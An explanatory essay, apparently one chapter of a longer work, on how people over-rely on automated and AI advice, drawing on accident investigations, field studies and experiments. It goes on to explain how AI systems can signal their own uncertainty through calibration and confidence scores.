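The doctors in the eardrum study had only one photograph and a line of text to check the AI's advice against. People at work usually have more to check against, such as other instruments, records or a colleague, and their mistakes have real consequences, so they should be harder to mislead. But systems in daily use fail far less often than those in experiments, and people are bad at watching for rare failures. Researchers can't ethically plant mistakes in a ship's navigation or a child-protection case, so much of the evidence comes from systems that failed on their own.

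### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the position error to a loose cable.

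The cable connecting the ship's GPS receiver to its antenna came loose about an hour after the ship left port. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading. These estimates did not account for wind and current, which pushed the ship steadily west of its route for the next day and a half.

The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm. From then on, its small screen showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers spent most of their time, and the map on the console still showed the ship on its route. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark.

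The officers relied on a loud alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from a position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. After the cable came loose, the GPS was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and heading as the autopilot, so the two positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent. Earlier GPS faults had usually set off the alarm, so the officers had good reason to think they would hear a GPS failure.

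They had plenty of other ways to find out.

| Available check | What happened |
|---|---|
| "DR" and "SOL" on the GPS screen | Officers copied the ship's position from this screen every hour, but all of them said they had not seen the letters. |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | The second officer considered it a backup and didn't look at it. Two others said they had compared it with the GPS, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. |
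| Depth alarm | It was still at its harbour setting of 0 metres. At the usual 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. |
| Radar | The second officer had set it to a range of 6 miles. A range of 12 miles would have shown Nantucket. |
| Buoys marking the shipping lane | The chief officer assumed that an object on the radar was the first buoy, without seeing it. The second officer never found the next one. |
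| Lookouts | They reported unexpected lights and, a few minutes before the grounding, blue and white water ahead. The second officer took no action. |

The captain had told the officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour. They plotted the GPS position, so the chart would have matched the console wherever the ship was, and the plotting did not work as a check.

The second officer told the captain that he had seen the missing buoy. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". He knew of evidence against the machine and explained it away, whereas most of Manzey's students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had either skipped a reading or failed to take it in.

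The NTSB found that the probable cause was the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, along with poor training by the cruise line, flaws in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. It wrote that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

### A fatal crash on Autopilot

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. He had been using Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip from the car's own data.

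While Autopilot was on, icons on the instrument panel showed that it was controlling speed and steering. The panel didn't warn of the truck because Tesla had not designed the system to detect crossing traffic. The collision warning and emergency brakes didn't activate either.

The car warned the driver only about his hands. He used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The message "Hold Steering Wheel" appeared seven times, and a chime followed six times. A second, louder chime never sounded, so he evidently touched the wheel in time. He once went nearly six minutes between warnings. The NTSB concluded that touching the wheel is a poor measure of attention, since a driver can do it without looking at the road.

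The driver only had to look ahead to check on Autopilot. The NTSB calculated that he and the truck driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react. He did not brake or steer. His last recorded action, almost two minutes before the crash, was to set the speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and to use automatic steering only on roads with entry and exit ramps. This road had no such ramps, but the car still let him turn on automatic steering.

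According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also blamed Autopilot's design for letting the car driver disengage from driving for so long.

The evidence of overreliance is weaker for the Autopilot crash than for the grounding, where the officers could testify. The NTSB could not establish why the car's driver wasn't paying attention, and inferred overreliance from the way he had used Autopilot. The truck driver, who had no automation to rely on, pulled across the car's path even though he had about as long to see the car as its driver had to see the truck.

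### Why accidents don't give a rate

Investigators open a file only when something has gone wrong. Their files leave out the driver who looks away for six minutes and gets home safely, and the ship's officer who notices two letters on a screen and fixes the cable. If ten ships ran aground after their GPS failed silently, the ten accident reports would look the same whether other crews had caught 90 such failures, which means crews missed one in ten, or 9,990, which means they missed one in a thousand.

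Calculating a rate of overreliance on Autopilot would require knowing how far people drove with it on and how often they stopped watching the road. The US road-safety regulator's inquiry after the Williston crash, which NHTSA (2017) closed without finding a defect, covered 43,781 Teslas, but a vehicle count doesn't provide either number. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers report the miles driven with such systems because regulators didn't have reliable figures. Accident files also leave out crashes that the automation prevented.

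Two cases are still enough to refute the idea that high stakes always keep people alert. The officers and the driver probably felt safe.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers measure how often people follow wrong advice at work, by giving them a record of ordinary decisions and a way to tell which advice was wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers at the county's hotline, who decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation.

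In August 2016 the county began showing these workers a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely the children were to be removed from their home or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", but a worker could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

Because of the fault, the software sometimes read nonzero values in a family's data as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been, then compared calls for which workers had seen similar scores. If workers had relied only on the score they saw, they would have investigated these calls equally often whether it was right or wrong.

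| What the worker saw | What the score should have been | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 | Higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | The same or lower | about 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | All calls with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Too low for the label | 57% |

Workers paid some attention to the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the "mandatory" label, up from 58% before, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%.

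They also seem to have made good decisions when they departed from the score. When they investigated a call with a displayed score of 11–15, a social worker visited the family to decide whether it needed services. Social workers decided that more than half of the families whose scores were too low needed services, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well mainly because they had other information. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, which still had the correct facts where the software had misread them. They had also learned to do the job without a score, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The officers on the Royal Majesty also had independent information, from the Loran-C, but they could steer by the map without consulting it, whereas a hotline worker can hardly decide about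 a call without knowing what the caller said.

The workers may not have spotted the fault, however. Someone who weighs both the score and the family's file will depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones, even without suspecting a fault. The fault also wasn't random, because reading facts as zero matters most for families with a lot on record, whose files would worry anyone who opened them.

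The workers were also better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls with correct ones. They investigated 57% of the calls that had the "mandatory" label by mistake. Some of those investigations were probably warranted, since a family that narrowly misses the label is still at high risk. But unnecessary investigations burden families, and the evidence that workers avoided these commission errors is much weaker than the evidence that they avoided omission errors.

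### Judges who see risk scores

Judges often depart from risk scores, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. Studies of scores for defendants awaiting trial found either no reduction in jailing or a smaller one than the sharp drop many people expected, in large part because some judges followed the scores much more than others. Albright found in 2019 that Kentucky judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and the racial gap in jailing grew.

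These judges did not defer blindly to the scores, but there is little sign that they corrected mistakes as the hotline workers did. Individual overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody learns whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court if released.

The closest parallel to the hotline comes from Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. The hotline workers did better with scores that were too low. Each group may have been guarding against the mistake it feared more, an unjustly long sentence for the judges and a child left in danger for the hotline workers. Because the errors in Maryland were human, they are evidence about deference to official recommendations in general, not to software.

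### More cancers found, despite possible bias

The largest trial of AI advice in everyday medical work had clearly good results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme who were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Sánchez notes that in an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

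According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software used in the trial sent high-risk images to two radiologists and all others to one, and it supported the radiologists' decisions.

In the reader experiments, wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. Both findings can be true, because the trial measures the balance of help and harm. Suppose the group without AI had 1,000 cancers. Radiologists would have found 738 at screening, and the other 262 would have come to light before the next screening. These later discoveries, called interval cancers, were 12% less common with AI, which makes about 231. (The drop was not statistically significant.)

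That is 31 fewer interval cancers. The AI might have helped radiologists catch 31 more cancers without leading them to miss any. Or it might have helped them catch 81 more and led them to miss 50 that they would have found without it. Both would give the same trial result. Each woman was in only one group, so nobody can tell which cancers radiologists would have found under the other method.

The balance of benefit and harm is probably better in practice than in the reader experiments, where the AI was wrong unusually often. Harm from a wrong low score would be hard to detect in the trial, because only one radiologist read the low-scoring images and a missed cancer might not appear for months.

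AI models do make mistakes on individual cases. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed the screening images of 46 women who later developed interval cancers. An AI model had marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. In those 11, a radiologist guided by the marks might have examined a harmless spot and stopped looking, though the study didn't test this.

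The trial's figures may also overstate the benefit. For the share of cancers found at screening to reach 80.5%, radiologists with AI must have found about 950 cancers in this example, over 200 more than without it. Interval cancers fell by only 31, so the other extra cancers would have surfaced later or not at all. Finding a dangerous cancer early can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm also counts as a success in these figures.

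### Questioning a chatbot

Chatbots are now the automated advisors that most people encounter, and conversations with them leave a written record. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed nearly half a million replies to chatbot answers. Some came from conversations people had shared publicly, and others from ChatGPT users who had agreed to have their conversations collected.

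In 368,644 replies to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, users questioned or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time, for example by asking for a source or offering a correction. In the rest, they continued without visible objection. A language model classified the replies. A human reviewer checked a sample of those labelled as questions or disputes and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, but nobody measured how many questions or disputes the model had missed.

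In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing, possibly because a user soon finds out if a piece of code doesn't run.

The study did not establish which answers were right, so the other 71.3% is not a rate of overreliance. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and users question 29. Those 29 might include all 10 wrong answers, or only about 3 of them if users chose at random. Only the first group would be judging well when to rely on the chatbot, but both would get the same score in this study.

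Transcripts also leave out what people do elsewhere. A user who looks up an answer in a reference book, finds it correct and moves on counts as accepting it without checking. The records don't show whether users clicked on links or privately doubted answers they didn't dispute. Biswas and Lin had to exclude answers that got no reply, so the figures omit anyone who read a wrong answer, closed the window and acted on it.

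## Do people learn when an advisor is unreliable?

To learn how reliable an advisor is, people need some way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The most direct way is ground-truth feedback, which means finding out whether an answer was correct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that everyday chatbot users may seldom get this feedback. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so they are badly placed to notice mistakes. The results of financial or dietary advice come late, and a job application may fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

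Even without feedback, people can sometimes tell that an advisor is unreliable. In an earlier experiment that Jones and colleagues review, people estimated the dates of historical events with help from an advisor. They learned to discount poor advisors although nobody told them the right dates. They may have known enough history to recognise a terrible guess, such as 1450 for the US Constitution.

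Even with feedback, rare mistakes take a long time to show up. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a person who checks 20 of its answers has a 36% chance of finding no mistakes. If it is right 90% of the time, and so makes twice as many mistakes, that chance is still 12%. To find the mistakes, people also have to keep checking while nothing seems to go wrong.

### A robot that feeds the cat

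Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine going on safari for 28 days and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. Each day they chose between a jungle trip, with pictures and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village. From the village they could check whether the robot had fed the cat, and phone relatives if it hadn't. The robot worked well until the fourth week, then failed three days in a row. The cat could survive only two and a half days without food, so it died if the participant spent those three days in the jungle.

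| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Of the 110 cats, 64 died (58%). Checking every other day, or 3.5 times a week, would have kept every cat alive whatever the robot did. Participants started close to that rate but gradually moved away from it.

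Participants saw the feeding result only on days when they checked, so they had less evidence than three good weeks would suggest. By the end of the third week, the average participant had checked about eight times. If each check revealed only that day's feeding, a robot with a 10% chance of failing each day would pass all eight checks 43% of the time. Participants who checked less learned less about the robot, and nothing that happened in the jungle could correct a mistaken belief about it.

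Before the trip, the researchers had shown each participant a video of the robot preparing food either properly or badly, and either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. Initial trust was 3.5 after the bad video and 6.5 after the good one. After a week of successful feeding, trust had risen to 6.8 in the bad-video group and 7.6 in the good-video group. The reviews made a difference of only 0.6 points at the start, which had disappeared a week later.

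Neither the video nor the reviews clearly affected how often people checked or whether the cat died. But 52% of cats died after the bad video and 64% after the good one, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference of 12 points. The evidence that early warnings wear off is therefore stronger for trust than for behaviour. Participants also had more reason to skip a check than a worried owner would, because the cat was imaginary and they had to watch the dull video of the drive.

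### Physicians and a meaningless label

The people with the feeding robot often chose not to look, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) showed 223 physicians the outcome of every decision. The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. An AI had labelled each of 60 fictitious patients as having either high or low sensitivity to the drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

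The patients' labels made no difference to their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

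| | Patients labelled "high" | Patients labelled "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the labels look right. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones. At the recovery rates above, about 19 "high" and 14 "low" patients would recover. Anyone who just counted recoveries would conclude that the AI had classified the patients well. To notice the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

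Physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to see that the drug in the second experiment was useless. They left only six or seven "high" patients untreated, so they had little evidence for that comparison. They had much better evidence for the "low" patients, with about 11 treated and 19 untreated, yet still gave the drug an average rating of 47. The ratings for "high" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps many physicians reported that percentage and ignored what happened without the drug.

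Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the AI. The disease was unfamiliar, nothing suggested that the system was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These are good reasons to follow the labels for the first few patients, but they are less convincing after 60 outcomes, and they don't explain why physicians credited a useless drug with curing people.

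The experiments don't show that AI was the cause, because no group saw the same labels from a human source. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, without describing the classification as AI-based. People may find it hard to learn from evidence that contradicts any expectation they are given at the start.

### A chatbot that is always wrong

The physicians had to work out from patients' recoveries that the labels were wrong. Jones and colleagues made learning much easier by telling some participants, after each conversation, which answer was right. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of these with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered again.

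In the first three experiments the advisor was an AI model, GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The fourth experiment used GPT-5 and added human advisors. The next table shows how often participants ended up with the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

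| Experiment | Advisor right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, participant sure and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: no feedback, participant sure and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: feedback, participant sure, AI advisor | 90% | 55% | – |
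| 4: feedback, participant sure, human advisor | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, four conversations were enough for people to become more selective. (Feedback can also teach people to correct for biased confidence scores, as experiments described later show.) But in the first experiment, 61% still switched to the answer of an assistant that had been wrong all four times before. They were unsure of their own answer to the fifth question, so they had fairly little to lose by switching. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would change their answers about 40% of the time by chance. Still, these participants rated the assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many followed advice from a source they had judged poor. In the third experiment, only 21% of people who were sure of a right answer gave it up for the assistant that was always wrong.

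Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference. In the third experiment, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded 48% of people to abandon a right answer they had been about 95% confident in, compared with 38% for the one that had been right until then. That gap could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that a bad record makes an assistant more persuasive.

The experiments also left out a clue that people often have in daily life, which is how often an assistant contradicts what they think they know. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each participant had confidently answered two of them right and two wrong. An assistant that was always right would therefore agree with the participant twice and disagree twice, and so would one that was always wrong. Participants could judge the assistant only by its arguments. The questions were also unusually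 misleading, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who asks about a subject they know well would probably notice an assistant that was always wrong much sooner.

Participants without feedback had some sense of when the assistant was wrong. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. In the second experiment, participants also rated the assistant that was always right as making fewer mistakes. Yet none of this made them warier in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

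Some participants in the third experiment got a one-line hint from the AI instead of a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed the hint if the AI had always been right, and 6% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversation made people more likely to follow the AI in every condition, but people needed feedback to tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one.

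People followed the assistant readily from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when feedback showed that it had been wrong. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the assistant proved reliable. People started with only moderate trust in the feeding robot, perhaps because few people have used one, whereas many participants were probably already familiar with chatbots.

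### Are people more careful with AI than with humans?

Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, participants ended up with the AI advisor's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

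The human advisors were other online participants, so this doesn't mean that people trust AI more than human experts. These participants had to argue against their own answer in 48% of conversations, wrote messages about a quarter as long as the AI's, and often couldn't explain a right answer. One claimed that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. These disadvantages may be why a good record helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisors.

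The AI's advantage here seems to have come from what it wrote, and probably not from the word "AI". The researchers described every advisor only as "an advisor". Participants with a human advisor were almost evenly split over whether their advisor was an AI, and their guess made no clear difference to whether they followed the advice. The Dutch civil servants described earlier likewise followed a prediction no more often when they thought an algorithm had made it.

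Evidence is mixed on whether people's attitudes to AI affect how they use its advice. Vinas and colleagues found no clear link between physicians' attitudes to AI and how closely they followed its labels. But Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment on telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among participants with AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI did worse, but attitudes made no such difference among participants with human guidance.

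### Saying "I don't know", and paying for accuracy

Jones and colleagues made participants choose between two answers and paid them nothing extra for being right. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer and paid some of them for accuracy. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that AI models were unlikely to have learned from text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

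In the first four experiments (1a, 1b, 2 and 3), participants in the AI groups could ask for the model's answer, while in the last experiment it appeared automatically. Participants in the paid groups gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
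|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, unpaid | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, unpaid | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", and fewer of their answers were right. Besides filling gaps in their knowledge, the AI must have led some people away from right answers they would otherwise have given.

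Only the second experiment measured confidence. In its unpaid groups, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100, close to their share of right answers, 28%. People with AI averaged 75.9, more than seven times their own share of right answers. Under the payment rule, answering makes sense for anyone who thinks they are more likely than not to be right. People with AI were therefore acting sensibly given their confidence, but they were far too confident.

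Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. In the third experiment, paid participants asked for advice less often, 4.5 times out of six compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. Paid participants also became better at overriding the advice. In the fourth experiment, where participants couldn't avoid seeing the AI's answer, payment doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. The researchers didn't record whether people looked up answers elsewhere. But if payment had led many people to search online, it should also have raised accuracy among those without AI, and in the last two experiments it didn't.

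Payment had no clear effect on how often people said "I don't know" in the second experiment. In the third, where a reminder of the rule appeared with every question, the rate rose with payment from 2% to 8% among people with AI and from 32% to 41% among those without it. Based on the shares in the table, paid participants with AI would still lose about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without it.

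The stakes were tiny, so larger ones might have had more effect. But Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, also paid people for good decisions and found that bad advice still misled many of them. Participants chose between two made-up index funds, one of which was always cheaper. According to a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), 64% chose the better fund without advice, 87% when a chatbot recommended it and 34% when the chatbot recommended the worse one. The chatbot had just as much influence when participants knew it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers, who were also paid, had less influence than the chatbot.

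### Are planted mistakes a fair test?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was usually wrong. But participants didn't know this, since nobody told them the right answers during the task, and their expectations presumably came from assistants they had used before. When the researchers tried the same questions on stronger models, including GPT-5.5, all of them failed on the hardest question but often got the others right, so expecting an assistant to know the colour of a football kit wasn't foolish. Participants' high confidence is harder to defend, though people who trust a usually reliable source will sometimes be confidently wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right.

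The fund experiment tested good and bad advice on the same task, so it allows a rough estimate of the overall effect. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, about 84% of people would choose the better fund, compared with 64% unaided. The chatbot would make choices worse overall only if it were right less than about 57% of the time. This estimate, like the earlier one for mammography, assumes that people respond to advice in the same way however often it is wrong.

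Of the experiments here, the third by Jones and colleagues comes closest to testing an assistant that is usually right. Its assistant was right four times and then argued for a false answer. With feedback, 67% of people gave up a right answer they had been sure of, compared with 38% without feedback. Feedback that protects people from a bad advisor can therefore make a good advisor's occasional mistake more persuasive. The people who gave up their answers after feedback weren't being careless, since the assistant had just corrected them on two questions they had also felt sure about.

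Planted mistakes also differ from ordinary ones in how the assistant defends them. The models in Jones and colleagues' four experiments had instructions to win the argument. They still gave way in 11% of conversations in which they argued for something false and the participant had started out disagreeing, but in only one of the 1,467 conversations in which they argued for something true. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions and may back down more readily, so pushing back could reveal some mistakes. However, only GPT-4.5 ever gave way, while GPT-5, with similar instructions, never did in 702 conversations.

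Participants who realised that the assistant was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. The difference affects what they should learn from its errors, because an assistant that mistakenly gets film details wrong may still be good at arithmetic, whereas one instructed to mislead could be wrong about anything. A good record is also evidence only about the subjects it covers, so seeing an assistant get fifty recipes right gives someone very little reason to think it knows the colour of the turtle in an animated film.

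## How can a system signal its limits honestly?

Ground-truth feedback shows people where a system is unreliable only after it has made some mistakes. A system could help people avoid many of those mistakes by flagging answers that are likely to be wrong as it gives them.

A signal of a system's limits is honest if it accurately conveys how likely the system is to fail. To be useful, it must also differ between cases the system gets right and cases it gets wrong, and people must notice it in time to act on it. The letters "DR" on the Royal Majesty's GPS screen were an honest signal, but the officers said they never saw the letters.

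### Kinds of signal

| Signal | What it tells the user | When |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | The system sometimes fails, but not how often or where | Before use, or permanently on screen |
| Stated accuracy rate | How often it was right on the cases in a test | Usually before use |
| Confidence score | How likely this answer is to be right | With each answer |
| Verbal hedge, such as "probably" | Some doubt about the answer or part of it | Within the answer |
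| Declining to answer | The system has no answer good enough to give, or a rule forbids giving one | Instead of an answer |
| Robot's speech or warning lights | A particular fault or doubt, if the robot has detected one | During the task |
| Robot's hesitation | Something may be wrong, but not what | Before or during a movement |
| Handing back control | The person must take over | When the system reaches a limit, often at short notice |

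People can't tell from a disclaimer or an accuracy rate which answer to doubt. The rate also holds only for cases like those in the test, so a camera's overall rate is a poor guide to its accuracy on photographs of snow.

Hedges and refusals do vary from answer to answer, but their meaning is less clear. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that hedging words are hard to turn into reliable numbers. A refusal may have nothing to do with doubt. When ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked AI models for particular words from well-known books, most refusals were about copyright.

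A chatbot's reply can also contain several claims, some much more likely to be correct than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, distinguish signals of uncertainty for a whole reply, for each step of its reasoning and for each word. In their example, a medical answer is reliable on general facts but unreliable on the details about listeria. A single score of 80% for that reply would leave the reader unsure whether one claim in five is probably wrong or the main conclusion has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

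### Calibration and resolution

Confidence can be calibrated, meaning that it matches accuracy, and still have little resolution, meaning that it barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose an advisor gives 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If it is calibrated, 78 answers are right, 54 from the first group and 24 from the second. An advisor that gave the same answers but attached "78%" to every one would be equally calibrated. But it would have no resolution, so its scores wouldn't help users choose which answers to follow.

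The separate scores help a person who is right 70% of the time on every case. That person can follow the 90% answers and override the rest, which gives 54 + 28 = 82 right answers. But the cases that are hard for the advisor may also be hard for the person. If the person is right only 50% of the time on those cases, overriding gives 54 + 20 = 74 right answers, which is worse than always following the advisor.

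| What the person does | Right answers if the person is 70% accurate throughout | Right answers if the person is 50% accurate on the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 70 | 62 |
| Always follows | 78 | 78 |
| Follows only the 90% answers | 82 | 74 |

A low score is therefore a reason to override only if the person is likely to do better on the same case.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten equal bands from 0 to 100%, and calculate

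ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × |average stated confidence − share right|)

A perfectly calibrated advisor has an ECE of zero. If the advisor instead stated 99% and 80% for its two groups, its ECE would be 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.134. The person who is right 70% of the time would then see no reason to override the advisor and would get 78 right instead of 82, unless they knew to discount the scores. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) found that people can learn to do this from feedback.

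ECE doesn't measure resolution, since stating "78%" for every answer also gives an ECE of zero. AUROC, one measure of resolution, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant 78% gets 0.5, the same as random scores, while the separate scores get 0.71. The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the separate scores get 0.150, compared with 0.172 for the constant.

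### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The language models behind chatbots write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible token at each position. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that these probabilities are the only confidence signal built into every such model. They work best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In a longer reply, a low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to phrase the sentence.

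*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that token probabilities may be less reliable for recent reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This may be because the final answer follows almost automatically from the written reasoning, even when that reasoning is wrong.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This needs no access to the model's internal numbers, but it takes more computing, and a model can make the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small test in which three of Anthropic's Claude models answered 48 hard science questions ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with an average agreement of 94%, but its most common answer was right for only 58% of the questions. It was also the worst calibrated,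 with an ECE of 0.35.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The number it gives is more generated text and may not match the model's internal state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contained a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy, but their stated confidence depended on a separate, nearly unrelated signal. Adjusting the stated number to match the internal estimate greatly reduced the calibration error. So a model can give an overconfident answer even when it has the information for a better confidence estimate.

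Researchers disagree about which of these sources is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that whether token probabilities or stated confidence performs better can depend on how researchers measure them, even for the same answers. Most users never see token probabilities and seldom ask a question ten times, so in practice they have only what the model writes.

### How calibrated are current models?

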